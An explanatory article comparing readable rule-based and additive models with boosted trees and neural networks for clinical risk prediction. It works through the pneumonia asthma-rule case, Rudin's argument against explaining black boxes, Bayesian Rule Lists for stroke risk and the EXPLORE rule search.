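# Rule-Based and Symbolic Learners for Transparent Medical AI, Compared with Boosted Trees and Neural Networks

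## Rules, boosted trees and neural networks on patient data

Rule-based and symbolic learners are machine-learning methods that produce a logical or algebraic expression a person can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, a set of logical clauses that vote, or a compact formula. Researchers train them on patient records to predict events like death, readmission or the return of a tumour. The main alternatives are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and neural networks, which pass the data through layers of weighted sums. These alternatives have a reputation for greater accuracy, but clinicians cannot read them. The usual argument for a readable model is that a clinician can find a dangerous rule in it before it affects a patient. Whether a readable model is less accurate, and by how much, depends on the clinical problem and on how fairly the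 researchers ran the comparison.

### Literals, rules, lists and sets

The smallest part of a rule is a literal, a single yes-or-no condition. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, describe it as an attribute together with a value. Take adults who arrive in an emergency department with an infection. "Systolic blood pressure below 100" is a literal, and so is its negation. Blood pressure itself is a number, so someone (or the learning algorithm) must first choose the cut-off, a step known as Booleanisation. A rule joins literals with AND and attaches a prediction. In this fictitious example the prediction is a high risk of needing intensive care:

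```
IF systolic pressure < 100 AND breathing rate >= 22 THEN high risk
```

The conditions form the body of the rule and the prediction is its head. Suppose 40 patients in the records match the body and 30 of them needed intensive care. The rule has a coverage of 40 and a precision of 30/40, or 0.75. A reader needs both numbers, because a rule that matched only four patients and was right for three would have the same precision but far less evidence behind it.

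A rule list puts rules in order, and the first one that matches decides:

```
IF systolic pressure < 100 AND breathing rate >= 22 THEN high risk
ELSE IF age < 65 THEN low risk
ELSE IF confused THEN high risk
ELSE low risk
```

A rule set has no order, and several of its rules may apply to one patient:

```
IF systolic pressure < 100 AND breathing rate >= 22 THEN high risk
IF age >= 65 AND confused THEN high risk
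(no rule applies: low risk)
```

These two models give the same prediction for every possible patient, but they have to be read differently. The third line of the list applies only to confused patients aged 65 or over who did not match the first rule, although on its own it seems to cover all confused patients. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, object to lists mainly because understanding a rule far down requires keeping in mind that every rule above it failed. A rule in a set can be understood without reference to the others.

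Rules in a set can disagree. If the set above also included "IF age < 40 THEN low risk", a 35-year-old with low blood pressure and fast breathing would match two rules with opposite predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues resolved such conflicts by using the rule that performed best on the training data, and gave patients who matched no rule the most common label. One of these two fallbacks decided 14% to 22% of cases across their datasets. Their method is designed to keep overlaps rare, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, point out that it counts overlaps only among cases in the dataset, so a new patient can still trigger a conflict. They knew of no rigorous method that guaranteed exactly one answer from a rule set for every possible patient. Rules can't conflict if they all predict the same thing, as in the two-rule set above, which amounts to a series of AND-statements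 joined by OR.

Other methods add up contributions from every matching rule. Clinicians know this approach from bedside scores such as CURB-65 for pneumonia, where each condition that holds adds points. RuleFit collects candidate rules from small decision trees and fits a weight to each, so a rule about age, chest pain and the electrocardiogram might add 1.2 to a patient's risk score. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the algorithm for clinical researchers in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. A Tsetlin machine totals votes from AND-clauses, which are rules that match only when all their conditions hold.

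A common way to learn rules from data is to add them one at a time. The algorithm searches for a set of conditions that covers many patients with the outcome and few without it, adds this rule to the model, removes the patients it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) explains that requiring a learner to cover every positive case and no negative ones would make it overfit, meaning it would fit chance patterns in the training data. Practical learners therefore allow some errors of both kinds.

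People wrote rules of this form before algorithms learned them from data. MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics, used about 200 rules written by hand from expert knowledge. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, give an example: if the patient has primary bacteraemia, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. They wanted a system that was not a "black box", and MYCIN could give reasons for its conclusions. A learned rule may look the same, but an algorithm chooses its conditions and cut-offs from patient records. Eduardo, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal algorithms for knowledge representation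 in clinical decision support systems research*, describe the older trade-off between hand-written rules, which are clear but expensive to build and maintain, and machine learning, which is cheaper but hard to interpret. Rule learners aim to produce clear rules at lower cost.

### How boosted trees and neural networks predict

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers lead each patient to one end point, or leaf. Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is therefore a rule. Gradient boosting uses many such trees and puts a number, not a diagnosis, on each leaf. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced the most common implementation, write the prediction for a patient x as a plain sum over K trees:

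ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

The model runs the patient's data through every tree, reaches one leaf in each, and adds up the scores on those leaves. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is usually on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a risk of 50%, and a standard formula converts it to a probability.

Training builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors that remain. Take eight patients, four of whom died, and let the model start by giving everyone a risk of 0.5. For each patient the algorithm computes g, the predicted risk minus the actual outcome. That is −0.5 for those who died and +0.5 for those who survived. It also computes h, the predicted risk times one minus itself, which is 0.25 for everybody at this stage. Now it tries a cut at age 65. Of the four older patients three died, so their g values add up to G = −1 and their h values to H = 1. The best score for a leaf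 is

w = −G / (H + λ)

where λ is a penalty that holds scores close to zero. With λ = 1 the older patients' leaf gets +0.5. One of the four younger patients died, and by the same arithmetic their leaf gets −0.5.

The algorithm scores this cut by calculating G²/(H + λ) for each of the two new leaves, adding the results and subtracting the same quantity for the undivided group. It then halves the answer and subtracts a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. Here the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.5 before the penalty. The algorithm compares this score with those for other cuts and other variables, keeps the best cut, and divides the new groups the same way.

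Chen and Guestrin multiply the finished tree's scores by a factor below one before adding them to the model. This step, called shrinkage, leaves later trees room to improve the result. With a factor of 0.3, the older patients' score rises by only 0.15, and their predicted risk moves from 50% to about 54%. The next tree starts from these updated predictions. XGBoost also learns, at each question, which way to send patients whose value is missing. This is useful for hospital data because many patients never had a given blood test.

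Each step in a boosted-tree prediction is simple, but there are too many steps for a reader to follow. A tree of depth 5 can have 2⁵ = 32 leaves, so 50 such trees can have 1,600. One patient's prediction is the sum of 50 leaf scores, reached through as many as 250 yes-or-no questions. Age may appear in dozens of trees with a different cut-off each time. Each leaf's score only corrects what the earlier trees predicted, so it means little on its own.

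A neural network uses layers of simple units instead of yes-or-no questions. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The last unit gives the risk. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to reduce the error. Even a small network with 20 patient variables, two layers of 64 units and one output has 5,569 adjustable numbers, and hardly any of them corresponds to something a doctor would recognise. There is also no single correct set of weights, which *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) counts as a further obstacle to transparency.

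### Reading the model, tracing a prediction, receiving an explanation

"Transparent" and "interpretable" are used in several senses. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized papers for claiming that their models were interpretable without defining the term. His strictest test is whether a person could take the model and a patient's data and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He distinguished the size of the model from the length of a single prediction, because a model can be too large to read in full even when each prediction takes few steps. A decision tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, too many to read through, but classifying one patient takes at most ten checks.

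Someone who must approve a model for use needs to read all of it, since a harmful rule might affect future patients. A doctor treating one patient may be satisfied with tracing that patient's prediction. Rule lists allow both only when they are small. Lipton argues that rules are not inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. There is no common scale for such comparisons. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use the size of a tree or the number of terms in a linear model as stand-ins for readability, but decline to rank different kinds of model by these measures.

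Even a correct trace can contain more than the reader needs. For an 80-year-old who is confused but has normal blood pressure and breathing, the trace through the four-line rule list above includes all four measurements before it reaches "high risk". Age and confusion alone are enough for that result, because this patient would be at high risk with any blood pressure and any breathing rate. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that such redundancy is common in decision trees and rule lists, and argue that software should compute the minimal reasons even for models that people consider readable. This is a fair point, though it matters less for a list of four lines than for one of forty.

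A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a model did, produced by a separate method after training. The best-known method is SHAP, which divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk among the patient's characteristics. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, and SHAP might attribute +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. These shares add up exactly to the 5-point difference, but they do not show which cut-offs or combinations the model used, and they describe associations in the model, not causes of disease.

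Billa and colleagues write that post-hoc methods approximate a model's logic, whereas the explanation that comes with an inherently interpretable model describes it exactly. Even when the explanation is exact, the rule it describes can be wrong about patients, so interpretable models need the same testing as any other model.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

The ten patients below are fictitious. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing intensive care, and the last column shows what happened.

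| Patient | Predicted risk | Needed intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
| E | 0.55 | no |
| F | 0.30 | yes |
| G | 0.20 | no |
| H | 0.15 | no |
| I | 0.10 | no |
| J | 0.05 | no |

Suppose the hospital raises an alarm at a risk of 0.5 or more. Patients A to E trigger it, and three of those five alarms are correct, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. Four patients needed intensive care and the alarm caught three of them, so recall, which clinical papers usually call sensitivity, is 3/4 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. All three figures depend on the threshold. With an alarm at 0.25, the same model would also catch patient F, and its F1 score would rise to 0.80. A difference in F1 between two models may therefore come partly from the thresholds their developers chose.

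AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the table, the four patients who needed intensive care and the six who did not form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each rank above all six patients who did not need it, D above five and F above four. The model therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

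AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. If the model reported only "alarm" or "no alarm" at the 0.5 threshold, it would raise the same alarms as before, but 12 of the 24 pairs would be in the right order and 10 would tie, for an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. A short rule list can output only as many different risks as it has lines, so it may have a lower AUROC than boosted trees only because its risks are coarser, even where both would lead to the same decisions.

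Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. The ten risks add up to 4.35, which is close to the four patients who had the outcome. The five highest risks add up to 3.55, compared with 3 observed cases, and the five lowest add up to 0.8, compared with 1, though ten patients are far too few to judge calibration. Halving every risk in the table would leave the ranking unchanged and AUROC at 0.875, but the predicted total would fall to about two cases when there were four, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag no patients. A paper that reports only AUROC would not reveal this kind of failure.

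These figures mean little if they come from the model's training patients, because a flexible model can partly memorise them. The simplest remedy is a held-out test set, a share of the patients that the developers set aside and use only for the final measurement. In cross-validation, they divide the patients into, for example, four parts, train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each part has been tested once. Every patient is then used for testing, which helps in small cohorts, but an average over the four parts can hide large differences between them.

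External validation is harder to pass. The developers, or preferably someone else, apply the finished model to patients from another hospital, country or period. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific marks instead of the lungs. A held-out set from the same hospitals contains the same marks, so it could not have exposed the fault. Billa and colleagues try to approximate external validation within one dataset by choosing test data that differ from the training data. This is more demanding than a random split, but it cannot reproduce the different equipment, coding habits and treatment practices of a new hospital.

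## Pneumonia risk and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project centred on Pittsburgh tried to use machine learning to help emergency doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients or send them home with antibiotics. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model, a set of if-then rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The episode is now a standard argument for readable models in medicine, but retellings often leave out details that affect what it proves.

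### Eight models of the same patients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Each record had 46 variables, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings.

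The rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) used two programs. The first searched the training data for plausible rules, such as "if age is below 23 and blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk", and the second picked a subset of them. When rules disagreed about a patient, a weighted vote settled the prediction, with more weight for rules that had done well in training. Patients who matched no rule were classified as high risk.

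The second program also needed a weight for each kind of error. When the weights were equal, its rules classed 98.9% of test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When wrongly predicting survival was weighted 30 times as heavily as wrongly predicting death, the rules classed 1,521 patients as low risk, and 15 of them (1%) died. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, but these rules were much better for choosing whom to send home.

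Cooper and colleagues evaluated all eight methods by taking the 10% of patients each method rated most likely to survive, counting how many had died, and repeating this for larger groups up to 60%. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The neural network did better than the rules at the 20% level, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers estimated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression and any of the other methods would take at least 27,000 patients, and usually hundreds of thousands. This dataset is therefore weak evidence that the neural network predicted best.

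The rule sets were also long. The learner produced six, averaging 204 rules each, while the network had about 600 weights. A single rule was easy to read, but reading a whole set would take some patience.

The gap was wider in a second dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) studied 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home. The models predicted death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care. On 686 test patients, the best network had an AUROC of 0.863 and logistic regression had 0.774. However, logistic regression had reached 0.829 with only 800 training patients and got worse with all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables, so its final score is a weak baseline. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly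 different from the network.

### Why the researchers did not use the network

Rich Caruana, who worked on the networks as a student, published the asthma story two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that the rule learner found the rule in one of the pneumonia datasets. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper prints the rule, so its history rests on Caruana's account. The pattern itself is better supported, because a new model found it again in the same 14,199 records.

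The team asked the project's doctors about the rule. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals would have admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and may seek help sooner. Together, these factors lowered their death rate to below average. This explanation is very plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement, not on an analysis of who received intensive care.

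The rule was therefore correct for asthma patients who received that treatment, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could go without the treatment. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients. They could not test it because their data covered only inpatients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but they considered such a trial unethical.

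Adding outpatients to the data helped only partly. The network from the 2005 study would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, including 132 whom hospitals had treated as inpatients. To estimate savings of about $1.5 billion a year, the researchers had to assume that those 132 would have done just as well at home.

The team could have repaired the network's treatment of asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

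The readable model revealed the asthma pattern, and the original team inferred that the neural network must have learned it too. That inference is reasonable, but the team did not directly observe the fault in the network. Some later accounts confuse the two models. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for instance, cite the case as an example of a black-box model that learned the wrong lesson about asthma.

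### An additive model with an editable asthma term

By 2015 there was an alternative to choosing between logistic regression and a black box. The model in Caruana and colleagues is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, and later software calls this type an explainable boosting machine. It writes a patient's log-odds of death as

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ depends on one variable, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pairs. Here the functions can take any shape, and boosting fits them with small trees. In ordinary boosted trees a single tree may mix age, blood pressure and oxygen. In the additive model each tree uses one variable, or one chosen pair, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve that a person can look at.

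The pneumonia model had 46 such curves and 10 pairs. Its age curve adds about −0.25 to the log-odds of death below age 50 and +0.35 from age 85, so this curve alone makes the odds about 1.8 times as high for the older group. The same paper applied the method to hospital readmission within 30 days, using 3,956 variables, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. A random forest averages many separately trained trees, and LogitBoost is an early form of boosted trees. These are the AUROCs.

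| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model's lead on pneumonia is too small to mean much, because with about 450 deaths in the test set, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. A safer conclusion is that the model lost no accuracy by being readable. On readmission, it tied with boosting, while logistic regression's AUROC was 0.03 lower.

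The additive model's AUROC on pneumonia was 0.014 higher than logistic regression's, partly because of Booleanisation. Medical experts had divided age and the laboratory values into ranges for the logistic model. When the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its advantage. Rule learners also depend on cut-offs, so they may have a similar loss.

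The model has a separate, negative term for asthma. An expert can remove this known error by setting the term to zero or redrawing it as positive. A fictitious 86-year-old with asthma might have a baseline of −2.2, an age contribution of +0.35 and nothing else unusual. If the asthma term were −0.3, the total would be −2.15 and the predicted risk 10.4%. Setting the term to zero would raise the risk to 13.6%, and redrawing it as +0.3 would raise it to 17.5%. The data include hardly any asthma patients who went without prompt care, so they can't be used to determine which value is right, and the expert's replacement is a medical guess.

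Deleting asthma from the data before training is a worse solution. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 variables, so a retrained model could learn some of the same pattern from them, where it would be harder to see. In the slides for a second talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) advises keeping such variables in the model so that people can find and correct their effects. Caruana adds that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

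### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is unfaithful to it in places.
2. On structured data with meaningful variables, a readable model can often predict about as well.
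3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models, and developers should stop trying to explain black boxes.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because one that matched it for every patient would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation matches the black box for 95% of patients, the other 5% could include everyone with asthma.

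This applies best to explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. SHAP works differently, and a SHAP plot of the pneumonia network would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. Post-hoc methods can therefore find some faults. But the team worried about faults that nobody had found, and a partial or unstable explanation gives little assurance about those.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations are too unreliable to justify a decision about a single patient, though they may help developers examine a model as a whole. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. The paper recommends thorough validation instead. *Why we do need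 Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) defends explanation methods and lists this difference between individual and aggregate use among the objections to answer.

An explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. IBM's Watson recommended a chemotherapy drug that doctors use only when cancer has spread there, and supported the recommendation with a study showing that the drug worked.

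Readable models avoid unfaithful explanations, but they do not fully remove the doubt about single decisions. An accurate trace could show that asthma took 0.3 off a patient's log-odds and still lead a doctor to send that patient home. Drawing on older work on expert systems, London (2019) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that justifying a recommendation requires knowledge of causes in the domain and principles for acting on it. A rule learned from associations does not provide that causal knowledge or those principles.

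The pneumonia and readmission results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, at least for tables of clinical variables, but the readmission model is readable only in a loose sense. It has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One patient's high risk came mainly from frequent earlier admissions and another's from cancer drugs. These lists help trace a prediction, but a hospital could not approve the model by reading all of it. Rudin also argues that when many different models predict almost equally well (a collection known as the Rashomon set), a simple one is likely to be among them.

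Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if there is a reason to read a model as well as measure its accuracy. London doubts that there is such a reason in general. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often done better by testing treatments than by trusting explanations of why they should work. McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021), in *Believing in black boxes*, similarly hold that explainability is valuable only as a means to goals such as performance and trust, and they call for robust empirical evaluation. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, summarises the thinking behind London's position as a demand for consistency, meaning that models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

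The asthma case weakens this view if validation means measuring accuracy on held-out patients. Asthma patients in the test set had received the same prompt care as those in the training set, so the rule would have passed validation. Testing on patients from another hospital would probably not have exposed the problem either, because doctors there would also consider asthma dangerous.

London and McCoy et al. can reply that the right test is a trial of the model in use. Cooper et al. proposed one in 1997 that would randomize whether clinicians saw the model's advice. Such a trial is a good test, but it can miss harm to a small group. Suppose clinicians see the model's advice for 2,000 patients, 40 of whom have asthma and are sent home on that advice, and the risk of death for those 40 rises from 2% to 10%. That would mean about three extra deaths among perhaps 200 in total, too few to notice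 unless researchers analyzed patients with asthma separately. Reading the model first takes little effort and shows researchers which groups to check. It cannot replace the trial, because a model with no visibly dangerous rule may still fail to help patients.

### Who has to read the model

Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but other patterns in the same data were harder to spot. The additive model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause. The 1990s rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so reading its rules would not have revealed that pattern in the network.

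Chest pain also shows why readers need to know how the data were recorded. The 1997 study lists "pleuritic chest pain" where the 2015 study lists "history of chest pain", and the two appear to be the same variable. Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain when breathing, and pneumonia itself can cause it. If that is what the hospitals recorded, a link to lower risk may have nothing to do with earlier heart trouble or faster care, and removing the term from the model could make the model worse.

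The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

Few projects report this sort of examination. Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023), in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, reviewed 198 articles and found that very few described physicians taking part. Researchers have since run experiments on whether clinicians notice a model's faults when they can see how it works. In a 2024 interview with the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, Caruana said that many end users never want to look at the model and prefer a red, yellow or green signal. He does want clinicians involved early in training, when they can help decide how and where to collect the data.

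## Short rules for stroke risk and primary care

The rule sets from the pneumonia project were too long for a doctor to read between patients. Two later methods limit the model to a few conditions. Bayesian Rule Lists produced a seven-line list for stroke risk from American insurance records, and EXPLORE searched the records of Dutch general practitioners for rules with at most five predictors.

### The CHADS2 score

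Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower this risk but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors estimate a patient's stroke risk before prescribing them. The CHADS2 score gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot. Its developers calibrated it on 1,733 patients. A later version, CHA2DS2-VASc, adds points for vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex.

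People designed these scores partly by judgement. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, tried to learn a model of similar size entirely from data. They started with a database of 11.1 million people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and selected the 12,586 patients who had atrial fibrillation and at least a year of records both before and after diagnosis. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the year after diagnosis.

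The algorithm could use sex, age with cut-offs at 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and conditions before the diagnosis. The study had about seven times as many patients as the CHADS2 study. The paper describes this as over 6,000 times as much data because it multiplies the number of patients by the number of variables.

### How Bayesian Rule Lists work

First, a standard search program collects as candidates all conditions, and all pairs of conditions joined by AND, that pass a frequency threshold (10% in this study). This left about 2,200 candidates. The search looked only for drugs and diseases that were present, so the candidates included "diabetes" but not "no diabetes". There are still around 10²⁰ ways to choose and order six of them, far too many to try.

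The second step defines a good list. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a list given the patient data, called its posterior probability, follows

P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

The last term is the prior, the probability assigned to each list before the outcomes are considered. Letham and colleagues centered it on lists of about three rules with one condition each, similar in complexity to CHADS2. Longer lists are allowed, but there are so many that each gets only a tiny share of the prior probability. With 2,200 candidates, adding a rule typically divides a list's prior by hundreds or thousands, so the extra rule must improve the fit to the outcomes enough to offset that reduction.

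A line of the list that covers s patients with a stroke and n without one contributes a factor of s! × n! / (s + n + 1)! to P(data | list). For example, 20 fictitious patients, half of whom had strokes, contribute about 1 in 3.9 million as one group. If a new rule splits them into ten patients with nine strokes and ten patients with one, the two groups together contribute 1 in 12,100. That is about 320 times as much, but perhaps not enough to offset the penalty for another rule. With 40 patients in the same proportions, the split makes the contribution about 355,000 times as large, and the rule would almost certainly be worth adding. The method therefore requires more evidence to choose a longer list.

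In the third step, the algorithm starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes adding, removing or moving one rule. It tends to accept changes that raise the posterior probability, but sometimes accepts a worse list to avoid getting stuck. After 50,000 or more steps, lists with higher posterior probability appear more often in the sample. The most probable list overall would often be too short, so Letham and colleagues chose the most probable list among those of about average length and complexity.

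Ordinary decision-tree learners are greedy, meaning that they choose the best first question and never reconsider it. To show how this can reduce accuracy, the same paper used finished games of noughts and crosses, where the task was to tell whether X had won. X can win in eight ways. Bayesian Rule Lists found all eight and made no errors on the test games, while two common tree learners, C5.0 and CART, were right 94% and 90% of the time. The test favours rule lists because the correct answer is a list of eight rules, and few medical problems have such an answer.

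### The stroke list

This is most of the list from one of the five rounds of cross-validation, with the risk of a stroke within a year:

```
IF paralysis of one side AND age > 60 THEN 58.9%
ELSE IF cerebrovascular disorder THEN 47.8%
ELSE IF earlier mini-stroke THEN 23.8%
... (two more rules, with risks of about 16%)
ELSE IF age <= 70 THEN 4.6%
ELSE 8.7%
```

One of the two omitted rules concerns a narrowed artery in the neck, and the other concerns altered consciousness in patients over 60. Paralysis of one side of the body often follows a severe stroke, and "cerebrovascular disorder" indicates an earlier stroke, so the top of the list mostly sorts patients by how serious their past strokes were.

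Heart failure, hypertension and diabetes, three of the five items in CHADS2, do not appear in the list. A hypothetical 78-year-old with all three and no earlier stroke has four CHADS2 points, while a 55-year-old whose only risk factor is an earlier stroke has two. The list reverses this order, giving the older patient a stroke risk of 8.7% and the younger one 47.8%. It also gives the older patient the same risk as a 78-year-old with none of these conditions.

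The paper reports a 95% interval for each risk, such as 54% to 64% for the first line. The widths of these intervals imply that roughly three-quarters of the patients reached the last two lines, where only age matters. About a third of the strokes occurred in that group. A doctor deciding about anticoagulants for someone who has never had a stroke would therefore get little help from this list.

The high risks at the top also need some caution, because the Medicaid patients' average risk was 14%, above the 9.6% that an earlier study estimated for people with seven CHA2DS2-VASc points. Medicaid patients may be sicker than average, but insurance records may also count follow-up care for an old stroke as a new stroke. The low risks have the same problem as the asthma rule. Anticoagulants may have protected some of the patients, so a 4.6% risk under usual care does not show that a patient would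 be safe without the drugs.

### Accuracy against CHADS2 and larger models

The comparison included LASSO, a form of logistic regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the two groups of patients. The values are average AUROCs over five rounds of cross-validation. For the last two columns, Letham and colleagues repeated the analysis with 8,368 women and 4,218 men.

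| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rule Lists, one list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| LASSO | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, average of many | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

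The single list beat CHADS2 by 0.035, but it had the advantage of being learned from the same database that supplied the test patients. CHADS2 was developed elsewhere and was not adjusted to this database. Among men, the lead was only 0.008, well within the variation between rounds. A fair test would apply both to patients from another insurer or country.

CHA2DS2-VASc did worse than the older score it extends. Letham and colleagues point out that in the calibration study for CHA2DS2-VASc, the estimated risk fell from 9.6% at seven points to 6.7% at eight, and they suspect that a sum of points is a poor model of stroke risk. The drop could also be due to chance, because few patients score that high.

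The random forest's AUROC was 0.018 higher than the single list's, so it ranked about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists, shown in the last row of the table, matched the random forest with the same patients and candidate rules as the single list. Settling on one list that a person can read therefore lowered AUROC by about 0.02. That is a small loss, though the study did not include gradient-boosted trees and covered only one prediction task.

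### EXPLORE on Dutch primary-care records

Bayesian Rule Lists samples from the possible lists, so it could miss the best one. EXPLORE, short for Exhaustive Procedure for Logic-Rule Extraction, is designed to check every possibility. Its rules are AND-statements joined by OR, as in this fictitious example with three predictors:

```
IF (age >= 75 AND heart failure) OR earlier stroke THEN high risk
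```

Erasmus MC's *Package overview*, the software's page, describes an exhaustive search over all rules of this form. The user has to limit the length of the rules because the number of possible rules grows very quickly. There are about 75 million ways to choose five variables from 100 yes-or-no variables, and about 8 trillion from 1,000, before counting the ways to join them.

The program saves time by skipping rules that cannot meet the user's requirements. Suppose the user requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, and the rule "age 75 or over" identifies only 60% of the patients who have the outcome. Adding another condition with AND can never raise that percentage, so the program does not need to test any longer rule formed this way. Strict requirements from clinicians can therefore make the search faster.

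The paper *EXPLORE* describes a version fast enough for real health records. Its developers compared it with seven other algorithms on five prediction tasks, using the Dutch Integrated Primary Care Information database. LASSO, random forest and XGBoost consistently had the best AUROCs, followed by an ordinary decision tree and EXPLORE. Three methods did worse: GOSDT-G, which searches for the best small tree; IHT, a regression with a cap on the number of variables; and RIPPER, which adds rules one at a time.

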